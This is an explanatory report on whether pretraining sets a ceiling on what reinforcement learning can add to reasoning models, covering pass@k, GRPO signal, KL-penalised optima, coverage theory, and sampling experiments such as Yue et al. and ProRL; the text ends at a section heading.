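# Does pretraining set a ceiling on reasoning models, and which compute matters if it does?

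## What would it mean for pretraining to set a ceiling?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing, sometimes at length, before it gives an answer. Developers build one in two broad steps. First they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus (pretraining), which produces a base model. Then they give the base model problems to attempt and reward the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning, or RL). Researchers agree that both steps improve the finished model, but disagree over whether RL adds new abilities or only brings out those the model gained in pretraining.

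If RL only elicits abilities the base model already has, progress at the frontier depends on the scale and data of pretraining, and a developer with a weak base model cannot catch up through RL. This question took on practical importance in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use a measure of pretraining quality to inform shared safety standards. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure does not depend on RL. A limit on pretraining would limit what finished models can do only to the extent that pretraining sets a ceiling on their abilities.

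### The training stages

Pretraining works through a huge collection of documents and adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word). Zitong Yang's Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), gives the objective as

$$\arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{d \in D} \log p_{\theta}(d)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the collection and $p_\theta(d)$ for the probability of a whole document, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. Solving problems does not appear anywhere in the formula. Whatever skill the base model has at mathematics or code, it has because that skill helps to predict text.

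This stage takes a lot of compute. Yang's largest run trained a model with 6 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using 265,000 chip-hours on Google's TPUs. That comes to about 3.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations (FLOP), by the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token. Frontier models take far more, though perhaps less than outsiders assume. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That upper bound is nearly three thousand times the compute of Yang's run.

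Many developers then add midtraining, which keeps the next-token objective but trains on selected text such as mathematics, code and worked reasoning. It uses the same compute per token as pretraining but usually covers far fewer tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, often from a stronger model, and train on the responses, again by next-token prediction. This can take very little compute. Yang fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning in 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

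RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the objective. The model receives a task $x$ and produces a complete attempt $y$, known as a rollout. An automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of software tests, returns a reward $r(x,y)$, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then adjusts the weights to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

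which is the average reward over the model's own attempts. There is no model answer to copy. Every attempt that earns a reward is one the model itself produced, and the argument for a ceiling starts from that fact. (Developers also run RL on human preferences, mostly to make models more helpful and better behaved. The dispute about ceilings is mainly about RLVR.)

In practice, developers combine these stages. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Nathan Lambert of Trillium Labs describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on reasoning examples, applied RL, fine-tuned it again on its own best outputs, and finished with another round of RL. It trained a related model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model.

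The cost of RLVR comes largely from generating rollouts, which have become long. Lambert reproduces Microsoft AI's measurements of a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median attempt at a mathematics or science problem lasted 7 minutes, while the median software engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns of acting and reading the result. Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training, including RL, rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and because total computing power is growing, the falling share does not show that pretraining runs have shrunk. Still, if RL only brings out abilities the pretrained model already has, the two companies are devoting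 a great deal of computing power to doing so.

### Two measurements: pretraining loss and pass@k

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text that it did not see in training. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on the token "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it after "I really like". If that probability is 5%, the loss is 3.0, and if it is 20%, the loss is 1.6.

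Each token's loss is calculated the same way, and the average is the pretraining loss. If the model gave "really" a probability of 2% after "I" (a loss of 3.9) and "like" a probability of 15% after "I really" (a loss of 1.9), the average over the three tokens would be about 2.9. The pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 19, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among 19 equally likely tokens each time.

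The loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI scored 13 of its base models on one fixed set of text from its own codebase. More importantly, the loss describes only the base model, so RL can transform what the finished product does without changing the loss.

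For problem-solving the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is what a user gets from a single try. Chen and colleagues introduced the usual way of estimating it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

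If a base model solves a problem in 3 of 100 samples, its pass@1 on that problem is 3%. Its pass@64 is the probability that 64 of those samples, picked at random, include at least one correct answer. They include none only if all three correct samples are among the 36 left out, which happens with probability 36/100 × 35/99 × 34/98, or 4.4%. Pass@64 is therefore about 96%.

Treating 3% as the model's true success rate gives an estimate of 1 − 0.97⁶⁴, or 86%. Chen and colleagues show that this method consistently underestimates pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists conditions for their own formula, including that the samples be independent and that $n$ be reasonably large relative to $k$, and a hundred samples is few for $k = 64$.

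The ceiling debate is about how to interpret the gap between the base model's pass@1 of 3% and its pass@64 of 96%. Suppose RL raises the model's success on this problem to 90 in 100. Pass@1 has gone up thirtyfold, while pass@64 has moved only from 96% to 100%. To a user, the model seems to have learned to solve the problem. But the base model could already solve it within 64 tries nearly every time, and the trained model now usually does so on the first. Sharpening means raising the probability of solutions already within reach without adding new ones. Coverage is the probability, however small, that the base model gave to correct solutions before RL.

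### Three claims under one name

"Pretraining sets the ceiling" can mean at least three things, and they come apart under testing.

The **hard ceiling** is the claim that RL cannot produce solutions absent from the base model's output distribution, so all it can do is sharpen that distribution. Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every possible string of tokens some probability, however small. The workable version defines "absent" as not appearing in as many samples as anyone could practically draw, which makes the result depend heavily on the number of samples. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 tries has about a 99% chance of looking unsolvable in a test of 100 samples.

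The **soft ceiling** is the claim that RL can go further than the base model, but that the compute it needs rises steeply as the base gets weaker. If the base succeeds once in 100 attempts, RL needs about 100 rollouts on average to get its first reward, and if it succeeds once in a million, RL needs about a million. A steep enough soft ceiling limits a developer with a finite budget just as a hard one would, so the practical argument is about how fast the required compute grows and whether anything can slow that growth.

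The **factual ceiling** applies only to knowledge. A model can derive a proof from what it already knows, but not the birthplace of an obscure bishop. From a failed check, the model learns that its answer was wrong but almost nothing about the right one. Someone can accept this limit and still think that pretraining sets no bound on the new skills RL builds.

The three claims make different predictions:

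| | Gains from RL | A developer with a weak base | A pause in pretraining growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | Pass@1 climbs towards the base model's pass@k at large k, then stops | Cannot catch up through RL at any budget and needs a better base | Gains continue until RL has used up the existing coverage, then end |
| Soft ceiling | Gains continue past the base model's coverage, at a rising price | Can catch up, by paying much more for RL than a rival with a strong base | Progress slows, at a rate that depends on how fast RL compute grows |
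| Factual ceiling | Large in mathematics, code and planning, small in unaided recall | Can catch up on reasoning and stays behind on facts, unless search tools supply them | Skills keep improving while stored knowledge stands still |

Even a hard ceiling allows large gains from RL for a while, since a base model may have unused coverage that takes years to exhaust. Rapid progress from RL is therefore weak evidence against a hard ceiling. One verified solution from well outside the base model's coverage would be much stronger evidence, and would refute the hard ceiling but not the soft one. An experiment in which RL added no facts would support the factual ceiling but would not show whether there is a ceiling on skills.

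### Who holds which view

Yang states the hard version of the claim, that no kind or amount of post-training can "elicit a capability that was never acquired during pretraining". This is partly true by definition, since to elicit something is to draw out what is already present. The substantive claim is that post-training only elicits, which Yang infers from how few examples the 26-minute fine-tuning run needed. (That run started from an "Instruct" model, which had already been through post-training, so it is not a clean test of a base model.) Yang's claim applies not only to RL but also to distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, which many people would expect to be a way around a weak base. Yang does think the ceiling can be raised, and much of the thesis is about doing so by having a model write synthetic text for its own pretraining.

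Pachocki's position is looser. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various methods in modern AI are "mostly harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. "Mostly" leaves room for RL to contribute something. Two months earlier, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), he described the training of reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought", which also sounds like elicitation. But he gives RL another job that is hard to put in either category. In an April 2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said RL's purpose is to help models learn more efficiently from what is in front of them while they work, and that scaling pretraining and RL together had brought the most progress on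 that problem so far. He seems closer to the soft ceiling than to the hard one, though he doesn't use those terms.

According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. This fits the factual ceiling most naturally. It could imply more if "knowledge" includes knowing how to do things, but Raschka leaves that open.

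An unnamed commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closest to stating the soft ceiling plainly. The commenter doubts that the base model caps RL, but thinks a bottleneck or a slowdown is "very possible". The commenter also doubts that RL merely elicits latent abilities, citing what RL achieved before large language models existed and how much compute OpenAI was putting into it.

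David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, place the limit in human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that in mathematics, coding and science, the text that could still improve a strong model is nearly used up, and that imitation alone probably cannot take a system past human level in many important fields. They use the phrase "impenetrable ceiling" for the limit that arises when human judges score an agent's actions in advance, because the agent can then never find a strategy the judges fail to appreciate. They propose that agents learn from the consequences of their actions instead, until experience dwarfs human data as a source of improvement. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs created by people and then generated a hundred million more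 through RL.

This contradicts the hard ceiling. It is a weaker argument against the soft one, because Silver and Sutton don't estimate how much compute it takes to learn from experience when the starting model is weak, and AlphaProof did not start from nothing. Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his cofounder call synthetic data "a big mistake", so they disagree with Yang about both the problem and the solution.

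Kaplan and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz both make a point about measurement. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture". A believer in the hard ceiling could agree with them on this, because sharpening also makes a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. But Kaplan also expects companies facing a limit on pretraining alone to put more into RL, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. That would be a poor use of money if RL could not improve models further, so Kaplan must think either that today's base models have plenty of unused coverage or that RL can go beyond it.

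## Why might reinforcement learning be unable to go beyond its base model?

In RL, a model learns only from its own attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce if none of them is correct. Researchers have made this argument more precise in several ways, which do not all support the same kind of ceiling.

### A group of failures teaches nothing

The clearest illustration is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work and which has become the standard method for RLVR. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO compares several answers to a single question. The model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, the checker gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the training code converts each reward into an advantage:

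$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

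Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact size of the update when $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct:

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average change to the weights that would make the correct rollouts more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the incorrect ones. The factor in front is largest when half the rollouts are correct, and zero when they all fail or all succeed.

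If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success is $1-(1-p)^G$. With 64 rollouts, that chance is 47% if the success rate is 1 in 100, but about 0.06% if it is 1 in 100,000. At the lower rate, a developer would need around 100,000 rollouts on average to see the first success. The median software engineering rollout in Microsoft AI's production run took 93 minutes. At that length, 100,000 rollouts would take almost 18 years of running time, divided among however many copies of the model the developer can run at once.

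Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at each of 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of 8, and 17% with groups of 64. Many of these are too easy for the model, which solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never. Bay and Yearick treat both kinds as silent at any group size, but this is too strong for the unsolved ones, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 will usually go unsolved in 64 tries.

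Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University propose a partial remedy in *DAPO* (2025). They discard every group in which all rollouts got the same reward, and keep sampling until the batch is full of groups with differing rewards. This raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. The method moves training towards problems the model already solves some of the time, but it doesn't produce a first success on a hard problem. The discarded prompts also still use up rollouts, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out.

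The hard part is finding a success, because the model can learn from one quickly once it turns up. A single correct rollout in a group of 64 gets an advantage of 7.9, while each failure gets −0.13. Most implementations also limit how much one update can raise a token's probability, typically to about 20%, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. (*DAPO* loosened the limit to 28% for this reason.) But even with the 20% limit, about 25 such updates would take the token from 1% to over 90%.

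This doesn't establish a hard ceiling, because the softmax function that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. In practice, a solution must turn up often enough to be found within a realistic budget, which *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) calls "effective" support.

A more important reply is that $p$ changes during training. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on easier problems can make it more likely to solve harder ones. If a curriculum of easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the chance that a group provides a signal rises from 0.06% to 47%.

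Qu's experiments show how much it matters whether a model occasionally solves a task before RL begins. The task was to apply two operations to a five-digit string: rotating it by one place and adding three to its first digit. Qu trained three small models until they performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but never showed them problems that mixed the two. None of them solved any of 150 held-out mixed problems in 64 attempts each. After identical RL, two of the models still scored zero, but Gemma-3-1B succeeded on 48% of its attempts. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once before RL began. After 100 examples of mixed problems, RL also worked on the other two models. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, started at 6% and reached 45%. The models are tiny and the task is artificial, but without those examples, RL completely failed to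 teach two of them a skill whose components they already had.

### Staying close to the base model

Many RL methods add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, write the objective as

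$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective for each prompt is $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is negative unless $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

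So the best possible model takes each response's base probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 22,000, and for $\beta = 0.05$ about 485 million.

| Base model's chance of success | Best achievable with β = 0.1 | Best achievable with β = 0.05 |
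|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero |

This is pure sharpening. Training multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so if the base model was ten times as likely to produce one correct proof as another, the trained model is too.

But the table also shows that the limit depends heavily on $\beta$, which the developer chooses. A one-in-a-billion solution is out of reach at 0.1 but well within reach at 0.05. Many developers now drop the penalty altogether. *DAPO* leaves it out because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too. Without the penalty, any model that always succeeds is optimal, however unlikely its solutions were under the base model. Developers can therefore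 lift the restriction the formula describes, but they still need enough compute to find the solutions.

### How many samples does the search need?

Foster and colleagues put a figure on that cost with the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\, \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the optimal model almost always gives a response that the base model gives once in 1,000 tries, the coefficient is about 1,000. Someone would have to draw roughly that many samples from the base model before that response appeared.

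They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework needs a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\{\,C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\,\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof imagines one high-reward response hidden among a huge number of others. An algorithm can sample from the base model until it comes across that response, or it can try out different settings of the weights, whose number grows exponentially with the dimension of the problem. (The second term in the bound is there because the KL penalty limits how far the optimum can be from the base model. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a maximum reward of 1, the coverage coefficient can't exceed about 22,000.) As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, this cap disappears and only the coverage term is left. Weakening the penalty widens the range of solutions that training can end on, but does nothing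 to make them cheaper to find.

Foster and colleagues also find that poor coverage need not increase the number of answers an algorithm has to check. A well-designed algorithm can choose informative answers and learn from relatively few rewards. That would be valuable if people were grading the answers, but in RLVR, checking answers usually takes much less compute than generating rollouts, so reducing the number of checks matters less.

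The bound may not fully apply to real training. The theorem covers a simplified family of models, equivalent to training only the last layer of a network. More importantly, its hidden response belongs to a single prompt, without the easier problems and hints along the way that a curriculum relies on.

Foster and colleagues show how much intermediate steps can help. If a solution has 30 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, it produces the full solution about once in a billion attempts, although no single step is difficult. Coverage is therefore terrible over whole solutions but excellent step by step. They present an algorithm whose computation depends on the step-by-step figure, provided that it can restart from partial solutions and that the optimal model has a suitable mathematical form. They regard it as a proof of concept, and it is very demanding in other ways.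 Still, it means that a very low success rate on a whole task does not by itself show that the task is out of reach.

### Where coverage comes from

If coverage determines the cost of RL, the next step in the case for a ceiling is to show that pretraining supplies it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, do this for a simplified version of next-token prediction. They define a coverage profile:

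$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the pretrained model. In words, it is the share of responses in the data that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so a lower figure means better coverage. They prove that good coverage in this sense is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws $N$ answers and keeps the best one.

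Next-token prediction improves coverage because of the logarithm in its loss. When the model makes a response $N$ times too rare, the loss on that response goes up by $\log N$, so a model can't have the lowest loss if it does this often. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can improve faster than the loss, without getting worse as responses get longer.

However, pretraining loss and coverage are less closely linked than the ceiling hypothesis requires. Pretraining loss is an average over all text, while coverage depends on the responses to which the model gives far too little probability, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee better coverage. In one of their experiments, on a graph-reasoning task, the model's average fit to the data kept improving while its coverage got worse, so choosing the checkpoint with the best average fit gave a model that was worse at solving problems in repeated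 attempts. This makes it harder to use a measure like Pachocki's perplexity to predict what RL can achieve.

RL also differs from best-of-N sampling in that it changes the model after every batch and then samples from the new version. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal conditions for RL to succeed are unknown. Their theorem also assumes that good solutions are reasonably common in the data, so it has little bearing on solutions nobody has written down.

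### Changing what the model sees

Some researchers think the ceiling comes from how developers apply RL to language models, rather than from RL itself. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) points out that a chess or Go program is given the current board, while a language model is usually given the entire history of its own actions. Many histories lead to the same board, so a model given only the history also has to learn that they are equivalent. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

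A Markov state is a description of the present situation with everything relevant to the next decision. Yuan and Xie first tested the idea on a ten-step combination lock, where one wrong move sends the player back to the start. A small network that was given its current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while one that was given only its past moves hadn't reached the end after 800,000.

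They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on three kinds of puzzle: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (a number grid with inequality signs). One version of the model saw its past actions, and the other saw the current board. Both had a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then the same RL, which rewarded them only for solving the whole puzzle.

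| Puzzle | Model sees | Average success, before → after RL | Pass@128, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Past actions | 16.1% → 93.5% | 98% → 97% |
| Sudoku | Current board | 34.2% → 97.1% | 100% → 98% |
| Sokoban | Past actions | 0.2% → 2.3% | 22% → 4% |
| Sokoban | Current board | 0.4% → 76.1% | 28% → 81% |
| Futoshiki | Past actions | 0.0% → 0.1% | 5% → 7% |
| Futoshiki | Current board | 0.1% → 75.0% | 11% → 85% |

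On Sudoku, RL only sharpened existing abilities, since both versions could already solve nearly every puzzle within 128 attempts. On Sokoban and Futoshiki, the version that saw the board went far beyond what its starting model could do in 128 attempts. It also solved 53% of a harder set of Futoshiki puzzles within 128 attempts, while its starting model had solved none. Both versions began with similarly tiny success rates on these two puzzles, so the starting success rate did not determine how much RL could improve a model.

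The comparison probably overstates the benefit for ordinary reasoning models. Yuan and Xie made the model output each action without written reasoning, because when it could reason, it often worked out the future boards itself. A reasoning model that writes down the current position may therefore get much of the same advantage. The method also had access to the true puzzle rules during training, and a puzzle board is an unusually compact and complete state. Yuan and Xie suggest the current codebase or a list of proved lemmas as equivalents for programming and mathematics, but tested neither.

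### How much can one reward teach?

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a different argument, based on how much information training provides, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that each token in pretraining supplies at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits for most of the training run. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit from an entire rollout. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token rollout, and less than a millionth of a bit per token for agent tasks that take a million tokens. Ord concludes that, on the longest tasks, RL provides something like a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

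A reward carries at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 in 100, it carries 0.08 bits on average. This is the zero-gradient problem measured in bits, because another failure provides almost no information when the model nearly always fails.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less than the limit in pretraining. Partial credit could raise the limit for RL, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each score. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program worked is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is of little use.

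Inferring a ceiling from bits also requires knowing how many bits a skill needs, which the argument leaves out. Picking out a method that the base model uses once in a billion attempts takes only about 30 bits, which 30 well-chosen pass-or-fail tests could in principle supply. Blind sampling would take about a billion rollouts, each carrying around 0.00000003 bits on average, which also adds up to about 30. So informative attempts are scarce, and anything that raises the success rate along the way makes them more common. A production run with a million rollouts a day could supply up to a million bits daily, or 125 kilobytes, which is very little text but might be plenty for improving a strategy.

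Ord reaches a similar view from RL's record. DeepMind's programs for Go and Atari games became superhuman through RL, so scarce information evidently didn't stop them from excelling in a narrow field. But training on one Atari game usually made the program worse at learning another. Ord hypothesizes that the scarcity will limit breadth, with models improving greatly at what developers train them on and much less at everything else. The Atari programs had no pretraining, however, so they are weak evidence about how well gains from RL carry over between tasks in a language model.

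### Which ceiling does the theory support?

The theory doesn't support a hard ceiling. That would require some solutions to have a probability of exactly zero, or every attempt to come from the unchanged base model, and neither is true in RL.

The case for a ceiling on factual knowledge is much stronger. An obscure bishop's birthplace closely resembles the hidden response in Foster and colleagues' proof, and learning where one bishop was born doesn't help with the next. The number of bits also matters more for facts, because many unrelated facts can't be compressed into a short strategy.

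For skills, the theory supports a soft ceiling that is harder to exceed on some tasks than on others. If a task offers no partial progress, the compute needed to reach a first success rises in proportion to how rare success is. If the task breaks into steps that the base model can manage reasonably often, or comes in easier versions, the compute needed can be exponentially lower. Pretraining still has to supply the steps, but a weak base model's failure on the whole task is then poor evidence of how far RL could take it. The theorems don't establish which kind of task is more common in mathematics, programming or research.

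## What happens when reinforcement learning is tested on a known base model?

If RL only sharpens a model, the base model should, given enough attempts, solve every problem its RL-trained version solves. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction. Its results started the current dispute, and most later experiments are responses to them.

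### Base models catch up

The team took Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and base models with 7 to 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and compared each with a version that other researchers had trained by RL on mathematics problems. Each model attempted every problem 128 to 1,024 times, depending on the benchmark.

The RL-trained versions were well ahead on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given more attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, though the starting models there had already received some post-training.

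Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves, training the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 hard competition problems and testing it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
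| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 nearly tripled on the test problems while pass@256 fell by five points. Most of the useful learning happened in the first 150 steps. After that, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, so some of the later drop in pass@256 may come from training too long on too few problems. Models trained with five other RL algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on pass@256 on the test problems, close to the base model's 69.1%.

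The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a list of about 50 programming problems, the RL-trained version failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not.

Distillation, unlike RL, let a Qwen2.5 model solve more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. The distilled model was fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A small model could therefore have done better on these benchmarks than it did after RL.

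### What does a success at large k mean?

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would hit the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that a model could guess without reasoning, the base model had valid solutions for 5 of its 6 clear cases, and the RL-trained model for 4 of its 6. The AIME check is small, but guessing helped both models, and it can't explain the programming results because a program has to pass a set of tests.

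One success in 1,024 attempts is nearly useless to a user without an automatic checker, but it could give a developer about to run RL the first reward that gets training started. Whether a model fails also depends on the sampling method, not just the number of samples. Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, those that make up 95% of the probability at each step, so their test excludes some solutions to which the model gives a positive probability. Pass@k at large k therefore measures how easily a particular sampling method finds solutions within a particular sampling budget.

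Pass@k can drop after RL even if the model hasn't lost knowledge, because RL makes its answers more alike, so 256 attempts cover fewer approaches. When Yue and colleagues made the RL-trained model's output as varied as the base model's, its pass@k rose slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the gap.

The team's own run also lasted only 450 steps, and they left open whether much more RL would eventually overtake the base model. Nearly all the mathematics models came from one family, Qwen2.5. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) cites earlier evidence that Qwen2.5 base models already reason well without special prompting. RL has less to add to such models. Llama showed the same crossover, but it is only one model.

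### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia addressed the first of these objections with ProRL (2025), a method for running RL much longer, and reported that it expanded what a model could solve. They started from a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not strictly a base model. ProRL keeps a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a newer version of the model in training. In the formula for the penalised optimum, each replacement lets training multiply the odds of success again.

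Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, ran a much larger sampling test on ProRL. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. They gave the models up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 at each puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection, then recorded which questions each model solved at least once. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never did and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

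Chance can't account for that imbalance, because luck is as likely to produce a gain as a loss when a question is equally hard for both models. But correct answers to a "lost" question may only have become rarer, since zero successes in 8,192 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of about 1 in 2,700.

The totals combine tasks with very different results. On one hard graph-colouring puzzle, an RL-trained ProRL model solved 96% of questions on the first attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt, against 4% for the starting model, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. Those three results are hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling,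 although such gains were rare.

Wu and colleagues also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematics dataset, starting from the same Qwen2.5 model. On Minerva, RL solved more problems on the first attempt (41% versus 36%), but fine-tuning solved more within 256 attempts (67% versus 55%). Fine-tuning did not reduce the total number of problems solved on any of the six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. So RL as these teams applied it tends to reduce coverage, but other kinds of training on the same problems can avoid this.

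### Tasks the starting model never solved

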